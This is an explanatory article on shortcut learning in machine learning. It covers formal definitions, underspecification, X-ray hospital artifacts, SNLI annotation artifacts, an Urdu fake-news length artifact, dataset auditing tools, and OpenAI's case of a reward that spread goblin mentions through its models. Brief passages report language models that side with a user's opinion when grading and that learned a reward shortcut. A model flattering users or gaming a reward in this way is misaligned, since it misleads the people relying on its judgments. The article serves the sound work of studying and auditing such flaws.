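# Why large AI models are hard to inspect: biases, shortcut learning and training data

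## Why models learn shortcuts and test scores miss them

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the examples in a dataset, but many different rules can produce the same match. Developers usually check the model with a held-out test, which uses examples from the same source as the training data that the model wasn't trained on. A model can pass this test using a rule its developers never intended.

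### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The paper narrows all possible rules to those that fit the training data, then to those that also do well on a held-out test. Shortcuts therefore pass the held-out test by definition, but unlike the intended rule, which also passes, they stop working when conditions change.

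Their toy experiment used pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A small neural network easily sorted new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned the positions. It could also have sorted the original images by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and there was nothing in the training images to show that shape was the intended cue.

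*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a more formal definition. A task maps a set of input features to a set of target features. Someone chooses which input features should decide the answer, and this subset is called F_relevant. Any correlation between the target and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious, and a model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

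Their running example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance. Waterbirds appear more often against water, so even a perfect random sample of the world would contain that correlation. But if a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the data was collected, and better collection can remove it. Whether a feature is relevant or spurious also depends on the task. For a model that should classify habitats, the water is relevant and the bird is spurious.

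The two definitions differ when a model relies on a correlation that holds wherever people use the model. This reliance may cause no extra errors for years. It still counts as a shortcut under the second definition, but not under the first, which identifies shortcuts by their failures.

### A worked example

Suppose a model sorts animal photographs into two equally common classes. The background matches the correct label in 95% of the images, in both the training and test data. The animal's shape, which is the feature the model is meant to use, gives the right answer in 90% of the images because it is sometimes blurred or hidden.

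| Rule | Held-out test | After the background correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 5% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |

The shortcut scores five points higher on the held-out test. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the 95% and 90% accuracies more precisely. Combining the two features would not avoid the shortcut either. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of the images, and the background is right in about two thirds of those cases, so the most accurate rule for this data is to follow the background every time.

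The shortcut does worse than the shape rule whenever the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, even without a full reversal. The original test set already contains some evidence of this problem. The background is misleading in 5% of the test images, and on those the shortcut rule is always wrong, while the shape rule is still right 90% of the time. The average score hides this failure, and although a developer who sorted the test results by background would notice it at once, they would first have to suspect the background.

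### Why models favour some cues

In that example, the shortcut is the better predictor. Models also learn cues that predict less well than the intended feature, and this needs a different explanation.

Models learn shortcuts partly because of simplicity bias, which *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes as neural networks' tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex, and perhaps more robust, ones fit the data equally well. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn patterns that involve few inputs at a time before patterns that involve many. A large body of research, recounted in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), credits simplicity bias with helping networks generalise at all, but the bias causes problems when the simple pattern is the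 wrong one.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into arithmetic by treating learning as compression. An ideal learner has to write down its rule, and then the labels given that rule, in as few bits as possible. For a rule p and N training examples, it minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits each label costs because the rule's predictions differ from the true probabilities. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. With few examples a short, crude rule wins. A longer and more accurate rule overtakes it once N exceeds the difference in length divided by the saving per example. If the intended rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

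So more data can drive out a simple shortcut, but still more data can bring in a complicated one. Suppose the images also carry faint traces of where each came from, and the origin helps to predict the label. Those traces take many bits to learn, so the learner keeps the intended rule for a while. Past a certain dataset size, the gain in prediction outweighs the extra bits, and the learner switches to a rule that may fail on images from new sources. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they added a colour cue and a bank of small watermarks. The features that trained networks used changed with dataset size as the theory predicts. The test covered only one semi-synthetic task, and the theory idealises networks as perfect compressors.

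For the photographs above, encoding a label takes about 0.29 bits given the background and 0.47 given the shape. If the background is also the simpler feature, both terms of the formula are smaller for it, and extra data from the same source only widens the gap.

Simplicity is hard to define for real features, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use two more practical terms in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. To separate the two, they generated artificial data from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more often than that. They mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers and multiplied the shortcut's signal by a chosen factor, which made it easier to extract but no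 more predictive. After training networks on 3,200 examples, they compared each network's decisions on a grid of 900 probe inputs with those of the statistically optimal classifier. They counted any reliance on the shortcut beyond the optimal amount as shortcut bias.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on this shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks showed more bias than shallow ones on the same data, and linear models showed little. The bias also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network relied too heavily on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive. This may be why image models rely so strongly on backgrounds, which usually fill most of the frame.

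A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks supports the experiments. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no availability bias, and that networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, always favor the more available of two equally predictive features. When predictivity differs, the network favors the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. A feature with 90% predictivity separates the classes by 1.28 standard deviations on each side, and one with 85% by 1.04, so amplifying the weaker feature by about a quarter is enough to make the network favor it. The proof uses several approximations and establishes only the direction of the bias, so evidence of its size has to come from the experiments.

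They also trained networks on bird photographs in which the bird indicated the class 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, cutting patches out of it or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy. A developer who measured only how well each feature predicts the label would have underestimated the problem.

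### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that arises even when neither the test score nor the training process favours the wrong rule. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Chance differences between training runs then determine which model it returns.

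They introduce it with a model of an epidemic, in which β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only this rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.4 with five both give growth of 0.2 a day. But each patient initially infects three others in the first case and two in the second, so the epidemics end very differently. In the simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

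To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated images. The scores of a second classifier, pretrained (first trained) on a far larger image collection, varied less than the first's on pixelated images but more on images with reduced contrast.

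The language experiment is more directly relevant to base models, the shared models on which developers build many applications. The team pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each version (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) twenty times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's association of occupations with gender matched the real share of women in those occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference came from pretraining.

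BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would vary. Changing seeds also yields only a small part of the range of models a pipeline could produce, so in that respect the study probably understates the problem. When models tie on the held-out test, though, a developer can pick the one that behaves better without lowering the test score. In the 95/90 example, by contrast, choosing the better rule lowers the score by five points, so someone has to decide whether the better rule is worth the loss.

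### The dispute over what is spurious

The formal definition relies on people to decide which features are relevant. Several researchers have looked for a criterion that could replace this judgment, but their attempts have not gone well.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. That definition would exclude useful knowledge. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which reliably go together although they are linked only through the moon. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, base their definition on attributes that do not predict the class and occur in more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can match the label perfectly in a dataset and still be spurious. They are surely right, because a signature that appeared on every waterbird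 picture and on no others would be the worst kind of spurious cue.

The broadest proposal, from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), is that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. If there are two labels, no word on its own should make one more likely than the other. The word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it also appears in sarcastic ones and after "not". A model that counts it as praise has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how sentences carry meaning.

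They also show why no realistic dataset meets this standard. Suppose the people who write or select examples discard a fraction r of those in which a word comes with an unexpected label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the expected label's share rises from one half to 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.1 that is only 52.6%, but for a word that occurs about 9,000 times, the imbalance is five standard errors. Gathering more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect and does not reduce it. The team ran a strict version of this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words failed, including "for", "to" and "there". Models had learned the imbalances too. When shown a single word and nothing else, a model fine-tuned on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage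 points more probability for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats different kinds of correlation alike. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. It is also less likely to hold in other data, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine a community in which "amazing" means bad. Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. If a dataset balances negation perfectly, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts anything alone, although changing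 either one flips the meaning. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, every word meets the criterion only at one exact setting of the probabilities.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against balancing datasets as a remedy for shortcut learning. In a training set of four examples, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these examples. In any dataset, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some of these correlations are knowledge. A reader asked who the president is, with no date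 given, assumes the question is about the current one, and a model without such defaults would be worse at language.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes an intermediate kind of feature, one that the label depends on but that does not determine the label alone. Neither the fifty-fifty test nor the causal test classifies these features correctly, and the paper argues that they are the more common kind in language tasks.

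Gardner and colleagues seem right that almost any word can mislead a model. But a criterion that nearly every word fails doesn't help an auditor decide what to check first. The causal criterion does, but it requires a causal account of the task, which the data do not contain. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the domain. This is a serious obstacle for a base model, because its developers do not know all the domains it will be used in. For example, the association between nurses and women is accurate when a model answers questions about the labour market, but it is an error when the model uses it to resolve pronouns.

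### What a correction would have to know

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study how well a user can remove a known shortcut's influence from a finished model without training data, labels or access to the model's weights. Their method rewrites each input once for every value of the shortcut. For a biography of a woman, for instance, it adds a version in which the subject is a man. It then runs the model on each version and takes a weighted average of the answers.

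The researchers prove that, under a common model of how shortcuts arise, this average is the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut when each value is weighted by its probability in the training data, given the rest of the text. They state that a user therefore generally cannot recover the weights from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

In their model, switching the shortcut shifts the log-odds of the answer by a fixed amount, and that shift is all a user can learn about the shortcut from the rewrites. Suppose 95% of one class and 5% of the other carried the cue in training. The odds of finding the cue are then 361 times higher in the first class. Shares of 50% and about 0.3% give the same ratio and so the same shift, but they need different corrections. The user sees a strong shortcut in both cases and cannot tell which training set produced it.

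Any fixed weights, such as a plain average, still provably rank the examples in the same order as the best predictor, although the predicted probabilities will be off. The model's own estimates of how likely each version of the text is give the correct weights if those estimates match the training data and the rewrites change only the shortcut. Matton and colleagues recommend running three checks on unlabelled data for signs that the estimates are usable, and using the plain average otherwise.

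The researchers tested it on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems, and the shortcut was an added sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The shortcut had a strength of 95% in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers reversed it in the main test. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The fine-tuned rows show models trained on the full text as well as the label.

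| Models and task | Uncorrected, cue as in training | Uncorrected, cue reversed | Corrected, cue reversed | Trained on balanced data, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, mathematics | 0.961 | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned, occupation | 0.988 | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Not fine-tuned, mathematics | 0.948 | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Not fine-tuned, occupation | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

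On the mathematics task, the accuracy of the uncorrected fine-tuned models fell to 5.9% after the reversal, close to the 5% in the worked example. The third row is more troubling because nobody had planted anything in those models. They already tended to agree with the user, strongly enough that their grading accuracy fell far below chance when the user was usually wrong.

The correction works much better for occupation than for mathematics, where even the balanced models were mediocre graders. It also lowers the mathematics models' scores from 0.961 to 0.725 when the cue appears as it did in training, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary held-out test would reject the correction. The user also has to name the shortcut and list its possible values before the first rewrite.

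## Shortcuts found in real systems, and how they were found

In the best-documented cases from real systems, people identified the shortcut by testing the model on data from a new source, hiding part of its input, or following up on complaints from users.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a chest X-ray model would work outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. They rebuilt CheXNet, a 2017 pneumonia detector, and gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

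They measured performance by AUC, the same ranking probability that Matton and colleagues reported, so 0.5 is chance. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from both systems combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The same model did much worse on each training system's test images alone, scoring 0.733 on NIH and 0.805 on Mount Sinai.

The reason was that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where it appeared in 34.2% of X-rays, than at NIH, where it appeared in 1.2%. About nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so a model that recognises the hospital can rank most of those cases highly without examining the lungs. After outside reviewers had read the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a simple check and ranked the pooled test images by hospital alone. This gave an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.5 for chance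 and 0.931 for the real model.

The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

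This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue, so the team tested this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
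| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the lowest held-out score had the highest score on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the two columns in the unbalanced sets is too large to be due to chance.

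Heatmaps in Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* suggest that a model for detecting pneumonia may have learned shortcuts. They mark the parts of an X-ray that push the model towards or away from a diagnosis. On one scan, two of the most worrying areas of the lung pushed the model away from pneumonia, while the lower edges of the frame pushed it most strongly towards the disease. On other scans, the word "PORTABLE" influenced the result. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word is associated with disease, probably in every hospital. An external test might therefore never expose a model that relies on it.

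Some cues were hard to see even for people looking for them. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers had to go through images by hand to find out that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one department's images with inverted colours.

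The investigation required images whose hospital of origin was known, the means to retrain the model, and data from a third hospital. It appeared in print a year after the CheXNet preprint.

Seven years later, Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove the traces of origin and failed. They took 100,000 images from each of four large public X-ray collections, including NIH's, and gave them the same file format and size. They then cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers sit. The model had to name the collection each image came from. They scored it by F1, which falls when a model misses members of a class or wrongly assigns items to it. Guessing would score about 25.

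A standard network scored 99.3. It scored 99.0 when given only the lungs and heart, and 88.6 when given only thin outlines of the organs. Cutting the cropped images into patches and shuffling them lowered the score only to 97.8, but shuffling every pixel lowered it to 62.5. The arrangement of the body is therefore mostly unnecessary for this task. Most of the signal is in fine texture, and some is in the mix of bright and dark pixels, which shuffling preserves.

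Dack and Dai showed that the cue is available, but they didn't test whether disease models use it. Two of the collections were also originally in a different file format from the others, and traces of the conversion may have helped the network. But these collections are often used to train medical foundation models, which developers then adapt to many tasks, and cropping out the markers and standardizing the formats clearly doesn't remove all signs of which collection an image came from.

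### Guessing the label from half the input

Around the time of the pneumonia study, language researchers found a problem in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues later tested word by word. Crowd workers had built it by reading photo captions and writing one new sentence per caption for each of the three labels (follows, contradicts, neither). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that the workers had fallen into habits. Other researchers had already found a similar problem when they showed that models could pick the right ending to a story without reading the story.

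They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone. The label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier given only one of them should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it scored about 53% against a baseline of 35%.

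In this partial-input test, researchers hide information the task requires and check whether a model still succeeds. The test needs only the dataset and a basic classifier, yet SNLI had been in use for three years before several groups ran it at almost the same time. *HypoNLI* (2020) credits three papers from 2018 with the finding, and according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), one of them found the effect in six of ten datasets.

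Counting words makes the habits easy to see. Workers writing a contradiction often used "nobody" or "no", or described people as sleeping. Workers writing a sentence that followed from the caption replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or purpose, which made those sentences longer. Some of this probably came from the instructions, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sentence that follows and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence.

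To see how far full models depended on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those the half-input classifier got right (Easy) and those it got wrong (Hard). The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall on SNLI, but 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, so the artifacts may not account for the whole gap. Deleting the Easy examples can replace one cue with another. For example, if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels.

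*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still guess labels from half the input when language models, rather than crowd workers, had written the sentences. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on another language model's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing contains similar patterns.

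The test has a blind spot for cues that need both halves. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that follow from the caption use only words from the caption, against 0.2% of the others. A classifier that never sees the caption can't notice this. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, generalise the method so that a developer can test any feature they can isolate. They measure how much usable information an input X holds about a label Y for a given family of models V:

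I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term on the right is the average number of bits the best model in the family needs to encode the label with no input. The second is the average number it needs with the input. In practice, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on blank inputs and another on real ones, then compare them on held-out examples. To test a feature, they can measure five quantities: how much the full input helps the model predict the label, how much the feature alone helps, how much everything except the feature helps, how much the full input adds once the model has the feature, and how much it adds once the model has everything else. A developer can require each quantity to be above or below a small threshold, which gives ten possible tests.

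In SNLI, the words shared by the two sentences held 0.289 bits, out of 0.969 for the whole input. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words held 0.563 bits out of 0.649. Offensive words are reasonable evidence of hate speech, so the number alone doesn't reveal a flaw, but training on those tweets does little to make a model learn anything subtler.

Zhang and colleagues also found an artifact in preference data, which developers use to fine-tune chatbots and which consists of pairs of answers marked with the one people liked better. In a set of 385,000 such preferences from Reddit, the difference in length between the answers held 0.066 of the 0.117 bits of information about which one people preferred. The team removed the pairs in which one answer was twice as long as the other and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. The average length of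 its answers fell from 109 words to 57, while its accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The length cue had probably been making the model wordy, although the smaller training set may have contributed. The checklist can also rule out a suspected artifact. The team had expected rare words to sway people's preferences, but these held only 0.006 bits, below the threshold.

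### Fake news that is longer than real news

Length caused a worse failure in a study of Urdu news. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual language model to detect fake articles, using a public dataset called Ax-to-Grind. Journalists had checked every article, so the labels were good. But the real articles were mostly short news dispatches and averaged 35 words, while the fake ones averaged 117.

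The model reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the same dataset. Haroon then ran it on a second Urdu collection, in which real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake, although half of the collection was real. A model that had learned "long means fake" would do this. The label counts are enough to show that the model failed, but the average F1 over both classes that Haroon reports, 0.005, can't be right, because labelling almost everything fake in a balanced set gives about 0.33. The reported figure fits the score for the real articles alone.

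A model trained on the second Urdu collection and tested on the first did much better, with an F1 of 0.771. Length may not explain the entire failure, because the first collection leans towards politics and the second towards cricket and film. Haroon recommends three checks that anyone can run: comparing the average length of each class, testing the transfer in both directions, and looking at how often the model predicts each label. One person did all of this with public data and one cloud graphics processor.

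The lengths differ less in Haroon's other datasets. In WELFake, an English collection, fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679. In a set of forum posts, sarcastic posts average 42 words and sincere ones 56, and in a set of tweets the ironic and non-ironic ones are equally long. A difference in length is also harmless if it doesn't appear in the model's input. Haroon's model received only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, and the average WELFake article has 1,127, so most of that difference was cut off.

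### Checking a dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats these two conditions separately. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), screened only medical images, while G-AUDIT also handles text and tables. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, July 2026) reported its publication in the journal npj Digital Medicine.

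G-AUDIT computes two scores, utility and detectability, for each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both.

When a disease affects the image, it can make a patient's age look more detectable than it is. If older patients have more cancers, a network could predict age from the tumour. In such cases Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each diagnosis, so that the diagnosis can't help predict age.

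They ran the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing attributes. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

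The three riskiest attributes are unrelated to the patient. The network received every image at the same size but could still recover the original image height, probably because height correlates with a particular camera or clinic. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three. The zero for skin colour means that skin colour doesn't help predict the label in this dataset. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others.

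To estimate the possible damage, the team added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real attributes, and then reversed its correlation with the label in the test. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is close to a worst case because the mark was perfectly visible and real correlations rarely reverse completely. The team also found less expected attributes in the other two datasets. In doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex on two of three tasks. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing entries, such as an unrecorded temperature.

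G-AUDIT needs no finished model, and a developer can run it once for each dataset and task. But it checks only attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&health illustrates the tool with a cancer clinic that often put rulers in its photographs, and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that gave 40% more false positives when doctors had marked the skin. Rulers and skin markings were not among the seven attributes in the audit of skin images, so that audit couldn't have flagged either. The tool produces a ranked list of possible shortcuts, and an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a legitimate clue.

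### OpenAI's goblins

All these datasets have a label for every example. There are no such labels for a chatbot's style, and people usually notice a flaw in it by reading the chatbot's output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) described how the company traced one such flaw through several generations of its models.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

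Users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ran a second analysis. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT was "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

To find out why, OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from signals that score them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. It was supposed to reward a playful style, but had apparently come to use creature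 words as a shortcut for recognizing one.

That explained the Nerdy responses, but a third of the goblin mentions were in other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only with it. The company's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Some of its answers then become examples for later fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

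The evidence about the reward is direct, because it comes from comparing answers to the same tasks. The evidence about the spread is weaker, because two rates that rise together could have another common cause, and OpenAI doesn't describe training a model without the reward to see whether goblins still appear. The loop is plausible, though, and the creatures in the fine-tuning data support it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after its first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction never to bring up such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant",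 according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

Users could spot the habit, but only the company could split its traffic by personality, inspect the rewards and search the fine-tuning data. The habit was also easier to find because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would have left no single word to search for, and readers would have had much more trouble telling the flaw from ordinary variation.

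### The flaws nobody has reported

A case report can establish that a flaw exists. It can also show how the flaw arose if the investigators can change the training data or inspect the rewards, as with the five X-ray training sets. Published cases can't show how common such flaws are, because they over-represent the ones that are easy to see or count. The pneumonia study depended on images from a third hospital, and the SNLI finding depended on a task that should be impossible with half the input. Models without such a check may have just as many shortcuts, but fewer papers report them.

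Even in medicine, where mistakes can harm patients and regulators keep lists of products, few studies could show how many AI systems rely on shortcuts. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Most of the devices therefore have no public trial that could have revealed a shortcut. This doesn't show that they rely on shortcuts, and their makers may have tested them in other ways.

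## Whether a base model's flaws reach its applications

A flaw in a base model could appear in every application built on it. It could also disappear during fine-tuning, or do no harm in a task where the cue the model relies on never matters. Transfer studies test whether a flaw carries over by measuring it in the base model and then in a system built on that model.

### Text on X-rays

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) traced a shortcut from a base model into a COVID-19 detector. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025.

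The base model was PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. Both models learn by matching images to captions. They turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.

The team simulated the shortage of COVID X-rays in the early months of the pandemic. They combined 342 positive and 193 negative images from a public, multi-source collection on GitHub with 2,597 negative images from the NIH. They left PubMedCLIP unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings.

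The classifier was right on 88.6% of the test images. It made no mistakes on NIH images, but it labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as COVID. With so few images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, and even 25% would be far too high for a diagnostic tool. As in the pneumonia study, anyone with records of where each image came from could have found the problem by splitting the results by source. Kauffmann and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such records and works before anyone has chosen a task.

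### How BiLRP explains a similarity

They used BiLRP, a method from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). It starts from the similarity of two images x and x′, which is the sum of the products of their embedding numbers:

y = Φ₁(x)Φ₁(x′) + Φ₂(x)Φ₂(x′) + …

An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), splits a single output of a network among the pixels of one image. It works backward from the output. At each layer it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does the same for pairs of neurons, one from each image:

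R(j, j′) = Σ over k, k′ of [z(j, k) z(j′, k′) / Σ over j, j′ of z(j, k) z(j′, k′)] × R(k, k′)

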